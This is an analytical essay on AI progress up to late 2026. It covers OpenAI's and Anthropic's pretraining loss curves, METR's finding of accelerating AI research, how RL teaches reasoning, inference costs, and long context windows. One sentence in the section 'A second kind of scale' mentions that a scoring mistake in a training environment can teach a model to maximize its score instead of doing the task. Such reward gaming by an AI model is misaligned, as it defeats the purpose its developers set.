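The exact multiple is less reliable than the change of direction, because fitting two joined lines means setting four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break) from only about a dozen points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's own range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

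The slow rate is also an average of two quite different periods. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within about a year, which is more than the fitted line falls in three years. It then barely moved until 2026, apart from GPT-4.5. OpenAI's record looks more like a fast start, a long stall and a fast resumption than the steady process with a sudden speed-up that "seven times faster" may suggest. Loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.76 in 2026, or 0.05 to 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is about three times that.

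Under a power law, each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute, so even a steady fall in loss would have needed an explanation. A curve that bends downward means compute, or the efficiency with which OpenAI used it, grew much faster than before.

### Two years of delayed gains

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that public information already accounts for most of the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, its president Greg Brockman described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could apply all the improvements its researchers had accumulated in the meantime. It could then use up its compute overhang, the computing power it had acquired but not yet put into a pretraining run,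 in a few quick steps. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for one of the largest runs, since outside estimates put those at three or four months each.

The size of the fall is about right too. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in about a year. Two missed years at that pace would add up to 0.16, close to the fall of about 0.14 from GPT-5.2, at roughly 0.9, to 0.76. This estimate of the normal pace relies on a single step, and progress might well have slowed after GPT-4 anyway. Still, a fall of this size doesn't require an unusual cause.

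GPT-5.5 also fits this account. thezvi notes that its loss was close to that of GPT-4.5, from February 2025, so the first part of the 2026 drop in loss only returned OpenAI's main line of models to a level it had already reached. The rest of the drop took the loss below that level.

gw doesn't claim that this account is certainly true, only that it is the null hypothesis to beat and that METR should have included it. That seems fair. It also makes a prediction, since a backlog runs out. If OpenAI's base models keep improving by 0.156 a year through 2027, two years of saved-up work can't be the whole cause.

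### More compute, or a better recipe

OpenAI published no training compute, and Raschka said he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP along the bottom. The scaling laws allow a crude substitute. If a developer divides compute well between parameters and data, the refitted Chinchilla formula reduces to

$$L = E + \frac{k}{C^{0.178}}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $k$ is a constant, and $E$ is again the lowest possible loss, or floor. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the floor for its code, so the best one can do is try several and see how much more compute than GPT-4.5 a model would need to reach 0.76:

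| Assumed floor | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 21 times |

A floor of zero is impossible in practice. The higher figures are large but possible for a company that spent heavily on chips after GPT-4.5, so more compute could explain much of the improvement in loss.

The same formula suggests that it didn't do all of it. Outsiders guess that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, and yet the loss fell only from 0.91 to 0.876. For a tenfold increase to buy so little, the floor would have to be around 0.81, and OpenAI's later models are below that. Either the guess is wrong, or OpenAI got poor value from its compute in GPT-4.5, or its training recipe has improved since. The last two are what gw's account would lead one to expect. (The exponent comes from experiments on general text, and code may behave differently,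 so this is a check on plausibility and no more.)

Recipes can improve by that much. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the start-up matched the open base model DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run used around half as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining and cost about $0.5 million. Magic then scaled up tenfold, for about $4 million, and clearly beat every publicly available open base model on perplexity tests. A drop in loss therefore doesn't prove that a run was larger. Magic's figures do show that a better recipe and a larger run work together, because Magic improved its recipe first and still gained from ten times the compute.

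### AI-assisted research

The most consequential explanation would be that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. METR, which had unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data, found some support for this there. Mowshowitz (2026), who also writes as thezvi, summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Since October 2025, capabilities at Anthropic had advanced at roughly twice the rate of the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up.

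METR was also confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster, in a passage quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). dprkay takes this to be only about the change in slope, which would still leave room for a one-time jump from a larger model such as Claude Mythos Preview. dprkay also lists noise and hiring as possible explanations, and 2 of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as a main factor. METR's strongest evidence is redacted, so outsiders can do little to choose between these explanations.

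This finding is harder to apply to OpenAI's loss. A doubling of the pace at one company doesn't explain a sevenfold change at another, unless the pre-2026 stall accounts for most of the ratio. Algorithmic progress also appears in the loss only after a full pretraining run, a delay that dprkay guesses is three to six months. For agents to have caused a break in February 2026, they would have had to be speeding up OpenAI's pretraining research already between August and November 2025. They may have helped a little by then, but it is easier to believe that they contributed to the models of late 2026 than that they caused the break.

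*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, also casts doubt on the Anthropic finding. It notes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were far too weak to help with research. The rate for Anthropic's scores also doubled once, in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got its gains from large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) a year after OpenAI did. If so, the capability trend is weak evidence of AI-assisted research. RL doesn't affect pretraining loss, however, so it can't explain OpenAI's.

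### Could the measurement be at fault?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and GPT-4o switched to o200k. thezvi relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this change. Loss is an average per token, so cutting the same text into fewer tokens raises it. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's losses on them add up to 910, an average of 0.91. An equally good model whose tokenizer cuts the file into 900 tokens would have the same total but an average of 1.01.

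An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would thus have made the models from GPT-4o onward look worse than they were. It would have hidden progress in 2024 and made the early line too flat, inflating METR's ratio. It could not have caused the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI later switched to shorter tokens.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. thezvi doubts, with good reason, that the small sample explains the shape. OpenAI scored every model on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample shifts all the scores together. A small sample can still make one model look better than it is by chance, but it is much less likely to do this for a whole series of models, each by a bit more than the last.

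Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. Ivanov measured the loss of 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting for differences in tokenizer. He tested them separately on web text, code and miscellaneous data, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the choice between them barely changed his results. Individual datasets agreed less well, though, and OpenAI's codebase is a single dataset. A model trained on other OpenAI code could learn the company's coding style without seeing the test files, which would lower its loss on those files more than on code from elsewhere.

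Delayed gains are the best supported of these explanations, and they require both compute and a better recipe. AI assistance probably contributed by the end of 2026. A measurement flaw may have exaggerated the contrast between the two periods but is unlikely to have caused the fall.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record helps test whether OpenAI's loss fell fast only because OpenAI was making up for its stalled years. If that were the whole explanation, Anthropic's loss should have kept falling at its earlier rate, because Anthropic had no such stall. METR compared the two records after Kaplan's article came out, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster during 2026, though the change is less distinct. METR attributes part of the difference to the earlier years, when OpenAI's curve was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

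This supports a mixed explanation. OpenAI's stall makes its acceleration look unusually large, but something both companies share, whether computing power, AI assistance or new techniques, also seems to have sped up pretraining. Two curves are too few to determine how much of the apparent acceleration comes from the stall and how much from the shared cause.

People can compare the shapes of these curves but not their heights. Each company measured its models on its own code, and one codebase may be much more repetitive than the other. The tokenizers may also differ. If one of two equally good laboratories used a tokenizer that made 10% fewer tokens from the same code, its losses would be 11% higher and would fall by 11% more each year. The ratio between its later and earlier rates would stay the same, so people can still compare whether and when each curve bends. To learn which company has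 the better base model, someone would have to run both on the same text and divide each total loss by the number of characters, or by another unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

### The missing break in the capability indices

If better prediction drives capability, a sharp change in loss should show up in capability scores, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, has a break at the corresponding time.

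On 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed a reason in a note that METR reviewed less closely than its full reports. By Techkoll's account, they think that models differ both in the strength of the base model and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. A reasoning model that can turn 50,000 tokens of working into a correct answer will do better on benchmarks than one whose reasoning goes wrong after 5,000, even if the two are equally good at predicting text. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so both qualities raise a model's score. The balance between these qualities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

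Suppose a hypothetical index rises 14 points every year. In 2025, 2 of those points come from a better base model and 12 from better use of its output. In 2026, 10 come from a better base model and 4 from better use of its output. The loss curve would bend sharply between the two years, while the index would rise in a straight line.

The idea fits what people know about OpenAI's models, which gained a lot from reasoning while their loss stayed the same. But it requires one source of progress to have slowed just as the other sped up, and by about the right amount. That could be a coincidence, or it could happen because a company has limited staff and chips and moves them to whichever kind of training looks more promising.

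Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving every model the same small allowance of output tokens. If the METR researchers are right, scores under that restriction should show a break in early 2026. Epoch AI studied the earlier acceleration that came with reasoning models and found that progress sped up on three of its four capability measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, where progress followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL had not concentrated on such conditions. WeirdML V2 limits attempts and tools but not the length of the working, so the result bears only indirectly on METR's idea.

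It is also possible that equal steps on either scale don't represent equal gains in ability. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.85 may not add as much ability as a fall from 0.80 to 0.75, and the spacing of scores on the ECI depends on the curve its designers chose. Two measures can therefore both rank models correctly and still disagree about when progress sped up.

### What an average over tokens leaves out

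Loss counts every token equally, although some matter far more than others. Most of the tokens in a program are easy to guess, such as closing brackets and names that appeared a line earlier. A few carry the decisions the program depends on. If a file of 1,000 tokens contains 10 such decisions, and a new model raises the probability of each correct decision from 1% to 50%, the average loss falls by 0.039. Making the other 990 tokens about 4% more probable instead would lower the loss by the same amount. The first change would make the model a much better programmer than the second would, yet each lowers the loss by slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

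A model's loss can also be high for reasons unrelated to its ability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on that text is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. According to oaoage, Kaplan makes a practical version of this point when he warns that the arrangement of training and the format of the evaluation can both change the loss. This is an inconvenience when researchers use loss to study their own models, but it becomes more serious if anyone uses loss to limit development, because companies would then have a motive to change it.

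The largest omission from these records is everything that happens after pretraining. Reasoning doesn't reduce the loss, as Pachocki himself says, and o3 scored well above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index even though its base model had a higher loss.

Loss is still useful. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Ivanov's data, a simple formula based only on the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI scores. The date stands in for all the later improvements that loss doesn't measure, which added 6.9 points a year. Because the data cover only 18 months, and loss and release date tend to move together over that period, it is hard to say exactly how much each contributes.

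### Why the records can't isolate size

The losses are strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI's base models improved more in 2026 than in the previous three years, and Anthropic's kept improving throughout. The losses also support the scale position, if scale means parameters, data and compute together. However, some of the improvement came from better training recipes, and neither company said how much.

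Parameter count can't be inferred from loss alone, because models of many sizes can reach the same loss. An overtrained small model can match a larger one, and cleaner data or a better optimiser would also change the size needed to reach a given loss. Separating these effects would require either the size, data and compute behind each point or a pair of models that differ only in size, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published neither.

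GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 show how much this matters. Their losses are about the same, so they sit at about the same height on the chart whatever their sizes. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model when it came out. If GPT-5.5 is much smaller, OpenAI found a way to replace parameters with better training. If it is just as large, OpenAI may have needed all those parameters to get back to the same loss.

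## From GPT-4o to o3: large gains without a better base model

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Their base models were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 was far more capable. Comparing the two is the nearest thing to an experiment that holds pretraining fixed and changes what comes after it.

Kaplan puts GPT-4o at 127 and o3 at 149. These scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines Anthropic's own benchmarks with outside ones, according to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one, as 机器之心 reports. That makes comparisons between the companies unfair to OpenAI, but it matters much less for two OpenAI models. Epoch AI's public index shows a slightly smaller gap:

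| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI (Anthropic) | ECI (Epoch AI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on one index and 18 points higher on the other. OpenAI made the 18-point gain in eleven months. It would have taken three years at 6 points a year, the pace of models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, which has a clearly better base model, gained about half as much over GPT-4o as o3 did.

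Equal losses don't prove that o3 was built on GPT-4o's base model. Two models can predict OpenAI's code equally well even if one was trained on much more mathematics. Some pairs of open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, and Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.7 and V3 at 133.1. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length and one that answers directly, which score 144.8 and 139.0. These gaps of about six points are a third of the gap between OpenAI's two models. They probably understate the effect, because developers often train the direct-answer version on the output of a reasoning model, as DeepSeek did with V3.

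Anthropic's models improved in a similar way. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. Most of the rise came with 3.7, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

### How checkable problems teach a model to reason

Mowshowitz's *o3 oh my* quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI, who called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) and said that o3 came from scaling up the RL further. OpenAI hasn't published its exact recipe, but a common version works like this.

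Take a maths problem whose answer is known to be 204. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with 204 and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If two attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each right attempt is then 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The training algorithm changes the parameters in proportion to those differences:

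$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{8} (r_i - \bar{r})\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(a_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $a_i$ for an attempt, $r_i$ for its reward and $\bar{r}$ for the average reward. Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(a_i)$ makes that attempt more likely. Updating them with the sum therefore makes everything in the two right attempts, including the working, more likely and everything in the six wrong ones less likely.

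The model can learn to reason without being shown how. Some of its attempts happen to include a written intermediate step, a check of the result or a change of approach after a dead end. Those attempts succeed a little more often, so training makes these behaviors more common, and over many problems the model's written reasoning grows longer.

If all eight attempts fail, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. RL therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, which is the best argument for Pachocki's view that later training mostly harnesses what pretraining has produced. But the base model's initial abilities don't limit what RL can reach, because the set of problems the model can learn from changes during training. A model that at first solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may solve it once in ten after practising on easier ones.

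Written working helps a model for two reasons. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so if it has to answer at once, it has very little computation for the whole solution. With working, it can calculate one step, write down the result and use it as input for the next. It can also go back and fix mistakes. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. If it learns to correct four out of five of its mistakes, each step is right 99% of the time and the whole solution 82% of the time, without any new knowledge of mathematics.

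### Paying for more computation per answer

Once a model has learned to reason, its users can get more accurate answers by letting it work longer, or by running it several times and taking the most common answer. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a vote among 50 attempts will almost always be right. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, however, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to be wrong. In OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini*, o3 with access to tools scored 98.4% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with single attempts and 100% with a vote among eight.

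A better-known test came in December 2024, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few coloured grids. Willison (2024) quotes the results from François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test. GPT-4o scored 5%. A preview of o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The extra computation halved the errors, but each doubling added only about 1.6 percentage points. OpenAI had trained the preview on the public practice puzzles, and the o3 it later released was a different model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* adds that the preview still failed some very easy puzzles.

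We can't tell from the released models how much of the 22-point gain came from better training and how much from longer answers, because OpenAI says it raised both training compute and reasoning per answer by another factor of ten for o3. The two also depend on each other. GPT-4o could have produced 50,000 tokens of working, but it hadn't learned to make much use of them.

### When progress sped up

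If this kind of training was that productive, capability should have started rising faster when it arrived. Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several maths benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test.

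On the first three measures, the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upward fit individual measures about as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the break in the ECI to April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and the break in METR's time horizon to October, with growth 40% faster. The April date seems five months too early for reasoning models to explain the break, but it may just reflect the method. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so the method places the break where the two trends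 cross. In September 2024, o1-mini scored about 4 points above the best model without reasoning, and the slopes of the two trends differ by 8 points a year. Extended backwards, the trends therefore cross half a year earlier, in the spring.

WeirdML V2 showed no break in trend, perhaps because recent RL hadn't focused on working within the tight limits it sets on attempts and tools. That would fit the idea that models improved fastest on what they had practised. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

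The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without easy checks. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum comment, also argues that people design benchmarks around what current models do, so the trends in two benchmark-based measures can change at the same time without confirming each other. This objection also applies to the GPT-4o and o3 comparison, which uses the same kind of benchmarks.

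Nostalgebraist observed that the 2024 break in the trend occurred in OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Epoch AI's scores are consistent with the late 2025 date. The score of Anthropic's best model rose about 13 points a year from Claude 2 (July 2023) to Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), then about 23 points a year until Claude Fable 5 (June 2026).

Anthropic's break may have been the same RL speed-up arriving late, as nostalgebraist suspects. If so, Anthropic must have scaled up RL well after first using it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason in February 2025 and caused no visible break. Anthropic's base models also improved: their loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. OpenAI's break is better evidence that RL sped up progress, because OpenAI's loss barely changed at the time.

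### Progress at a fixed loss since then

Ivanov's estimate suggests that the jump from GPT-4o to o3 was not a one-time gain. Open-weight models at a fixed loss improved by 6.9 ECI points a year, which is 52% (35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the open-weight frontier gained as a whole. The estimate covers only reasoning models, so it excludes the first step from direct answers to reasoning.

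Ivanov was unsure that this figure applies to closed models, and there are good reasons for doubt. The leading closed laboratories can probably afford more RL. Open-weight developers can also train on the output of closed models, which would raise their scores at a given loss without any advance of their own.

OpenAI's record allows a rough check. According to thezvi, the loss of OpenAI's main models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 a year later, OpenAI's ECI rose from 142.7 to 153.3, about 11 points a year. That is roughly three quarters of the frontier's 14 points a year, at the top of Ivanov's range. This comparison uses only one company and two endpoints, but it suggests that 52% is, if anything, too low for a closed laboratory that puts most of its effort into later training.

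### Are the gains affordable?

Toby Ord has raised a different doubt about this kind of progress. A company pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its users, but long reasoning costs money every time the model answers. If RL helps mainly by letting models make use of longer reasoning, each further gain makes every task more expensive, and progress will stop when customers won't pay the higher price.

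Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues the opposite. (Inference means running a model after training.) A reader of that post suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. Longer jobs should cost more. Suppose an agent spends $5 on a job that would take a person one hour, and its successor spends $50 on a job that would take ten. The cost per job has gone up tenfold, but replacing an hour of human work still costs $5. If the successor spent $500, that hourly cost would rise to $50, which would support Ord's view. Redwood's fuller cost analysis concludes that AI hasn't improved by becoming less affordable.

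Costs also fall after a model comes out. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% two months after releasing it, and Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI research manager Ted Sanders confirming that the weights were the same. A company can cut prices by accepting a lower profit margin, so smaller models that reach similar scores are better evidence. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model from April 2026, uses only 3 billion parameters for each token but scores 145.0 on the ECI, above o1 and two points below o3.

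This answers part of Ord's objection. Gains that were expensive in 2024 had become cheap by 2026, so running costs delay widespread use of a new capability more than they cap it. They can still limit what the newest models do at any given time. For example, few customers would have paid for the 12-percentage-point gain on ARC, which took 172 times as much computation.

### A second kind of scale

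OpenAI reports that more RL compute improved performance during o3's development, just as more pretraining compute had for the GPT series. This makes o3 a success for scale, if scale means the total effort that goes into training. But it is not evidence that adding parameters helps, because RL changes the values of the parameters a model already has.

RL also requires different inputs from pretraining. Instead of text, it needs tasks, each with a reliable way to score the result. Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments, according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article, and a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. More chips wouldn't directly solve a laboratory's shortage of good tasks. The computation spent on each answer isn't part of training, so it counts as neither pretraining nor RL.

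Do a better base model and more RL replace each other, or do their gains add up? GPT-5.5, from April 2026, makes a rough test possible, because thezvi notes that its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's:

| ECI | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 128.8 | o3: 147.1 |
| Loss about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137.6 | GPT-5.5: 158.7 |

The better base model added 8.8 points without reasoning, and reasoning training added 18.3 without a better base model. If the two gains simply add up, a model with both should score 155.9. GPT-5.5 scored slightly more, but it also benefited from another year of RL work, which should have added several points by itself. The two gains therefore probably overlap a little, but they mostly add, so better pretraining was still useful after o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's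 view that a given loss usually guarantees a minimum level of capability but sets no maximum.

So model size was not the bottleneck in 2024 and early 2025. A much larger pretraining run added about 9 points, while RL with longer reasoning added 18, from a stage of training that had until then received about a hundredth of the compute. Gains this easy may not be repeatable. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum comment from before the 2026 models, argues that RL was just catching up with pretraining in scale, that it had nearly done so by the time of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, and that this might only bring later progress forward by less than a year. The frontier hasn't slowed since. It rose about 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But pretraining was improving quickly again by 2026, and it may have become the main source of progress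 just as the easy gains from RL ran out.

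## Million-token context windows and how much of them models can use

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, or about three pages of text. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning would fill that window more than 20 times. Windows therefore had to grow before reinforcement learning could bring the gains it did. People who call window length the bottleneck make the stronger claim that lengthening windows further would speed progress more than anything else.

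### From 2,000 tokens to a million

| Model | Released | Window (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 128,000 |
| Claude 2.1 | November 2023 | 200,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1,000,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 400,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1,050,000 |
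| Gemini 4 | Late 2026 | 1,048,576 |

The longest context window among leading models grew almost 500-fold in under four years and has barely changed since. Breunig (2026) recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* that people in 2024 hoped a large enough window would let developers put everything in it and leave the model to sort it out. Google advertised its million-token window as holding more than 700,000 words or 30,000 lines of code. Meta's Llama 4 Scout later offered ten million tokens, but it was hard to run and never became widely used.

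The leading models of late 2026 all have context windows of about a million tokens. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's window holds at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Willison gives 1 million for Claude Fable 5, and AI Toolbox lists all four Gemini 4 models at 1,048,576. OpenAI's windows shrank for a while. GPT-4.1 had a million-token window in April 2025, but GPT-5.2 had 400,000, according to Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*.

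### Why length is expensive

A transformer uses earlier text through an operation called attention. In each layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token $t$, the layer multiplies that token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\,v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

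Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $o_t$ is the output. The weights add up to 1. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

Each token needs as many comparisons as its position in the text (the thousandth needs a thousand), so a text of $n$ tokens needs about $n^2/2$. Filling GPT-3's window took about 2 million comparisons per head, and filling a million-token window takes 500 billion. The larger window holds about 490 times as many tokens but needs almost 240,000 times as many comparisons.

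The rest of the model's computation per token doesn't depend on length, so attention adds little for short texts. In a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, everything except attention's comparisons between tokens takes about 140 billion operations per token. The comparisons add about 2.6 million operations for each token already in the context, so they equal the rest at about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, they take about 19 times as many operations as everything else.

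Memory is the other cost. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Suppose the 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values, a common way to save space. Each token then adds one key and one value for each of 8 heads in each of 80 layers:

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.33 \text{ MB}$$

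The key-value cache for a million tokens takes about 328 GB. The model's parameters take 140 GB at the same precision, so one user's full window needs more than twice as much memory as the parameters. The chips also have to read the whole cache for every token they generate.

Prices reflect these costs. AI2SQL's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI charges higher rates for requests above roughly 272,000 input tokens. Keeping the cache between requests saves a lot of money. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million new input tokens and $0.20 per million read from the cache. At those prices, a 900,000-token agent history would cost $7.20 per step without the cache and $0.18 with it. Over 100 steps, the history would cost $720 without the cache and about $25 with it, including $7.20 to process it the first time.

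### Sparse and linear attention

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. The simplest version is a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to the last $w$ tokens. The primer *Gemma 4* explains that this cuts the work for $n$ tokens from about $n^2$ to $n \cdot w$. If $w$ is 1,024, the millionth token needs 1,024 comparisons instead of a million.

The layer then has no direct access to anything further back. Information can still travel in stages, because a token can pick up information from 1,000 tokens earlier in one layer and pass it on in the next. But even if all 80 layers in the example passed a fact along, it would travel only about 82,000 tokens and could lose detail at every stage.

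Google's Gemma 4 models therefore combine sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes a "memory explosion" in the cache at long lengths and gives a ratio of five sliding-window layers to each full-attention layer. In the 80-layer example, that ratio would leave about 13 full-attention layers and reduce the cache from 328 GB to about 54 GB. The cache would still grow in proportion to length, and attention compute in those 13 layers would still grow quadratically.

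Other sparse designs use a small scoring network to select the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. The model can still use distant text, but only the tokens the network selects. The full cache also has to stay in memory, because the network might select any of it later.

Linear attention changes the formula itself. It replaces the exponential with a plain product, $\phi(q_t)\cdot\phi(k_i)$, where $\phi$ is some simple function. The layer can then add each key and value to a running total and discard them:

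$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\,v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t \propto \phi(q_t)^{\top} S_t$$

In the example, $S$ is a 128 by 128 table of numbers for each head. The table stays the same size however long the text is, so memory use is constant, and computation grows only in proportion to length. However, the design sacrifices exact recall. Each table can hold at most 128 key-value pairs without interference, so after a million tokens most details have blurred together.

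*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two models with related designs, RWKV and Mamba. Both scored far below Llama 2, an ordinary transformer, on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, and both got much worse at 8,000. The result is weak evidence against the approach as a whole, because these were early models and the Mamba model had 2.8 billion parameters, compared with Llama 2's 7 billion.

### Measuring effective context

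A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. Its effective context is the longest input it still handles well, and this length depends on the task. For a while, developers mostly advertised results on the easiest task, the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester hides a sentence containing a number in a long text made of unrelated essays and asks the model for the number. By 2024, most long-context models scored close to 100% on this test.

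Hsieh and colleagues, a team at Nvidia, built RULER because they thought this test measured only a superficial skill. Its 13 tasks are of four kinds:

- **Retrieval** tasks have several needles, some of them decoys.
- **Tracing** tasks scatter statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text, and ask for every variable with a given value.
- **Aggregation** tasks ask for the most common words in a very long list.
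- **Question answering** tasks hide the paragraph with the answer among random other paragraphs.

The researchers ran 17 models on 500 examples of each task at six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They set the pass mark at 85.6%, Llama 2's score at 4,000 tokens, and defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which it passed.

| Model | Claimed length | Effective length | Score at 4,000 | Score at 32,000 | Score at 128,000 |
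| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| GradientAI's Llama 3 (70B) | 1 million | 16,000 | 95.1% | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| LWM (7B) | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% |

All 17 models tested had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half of them passed at that length. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length tested, the longest of which was about an eighth of its context window.

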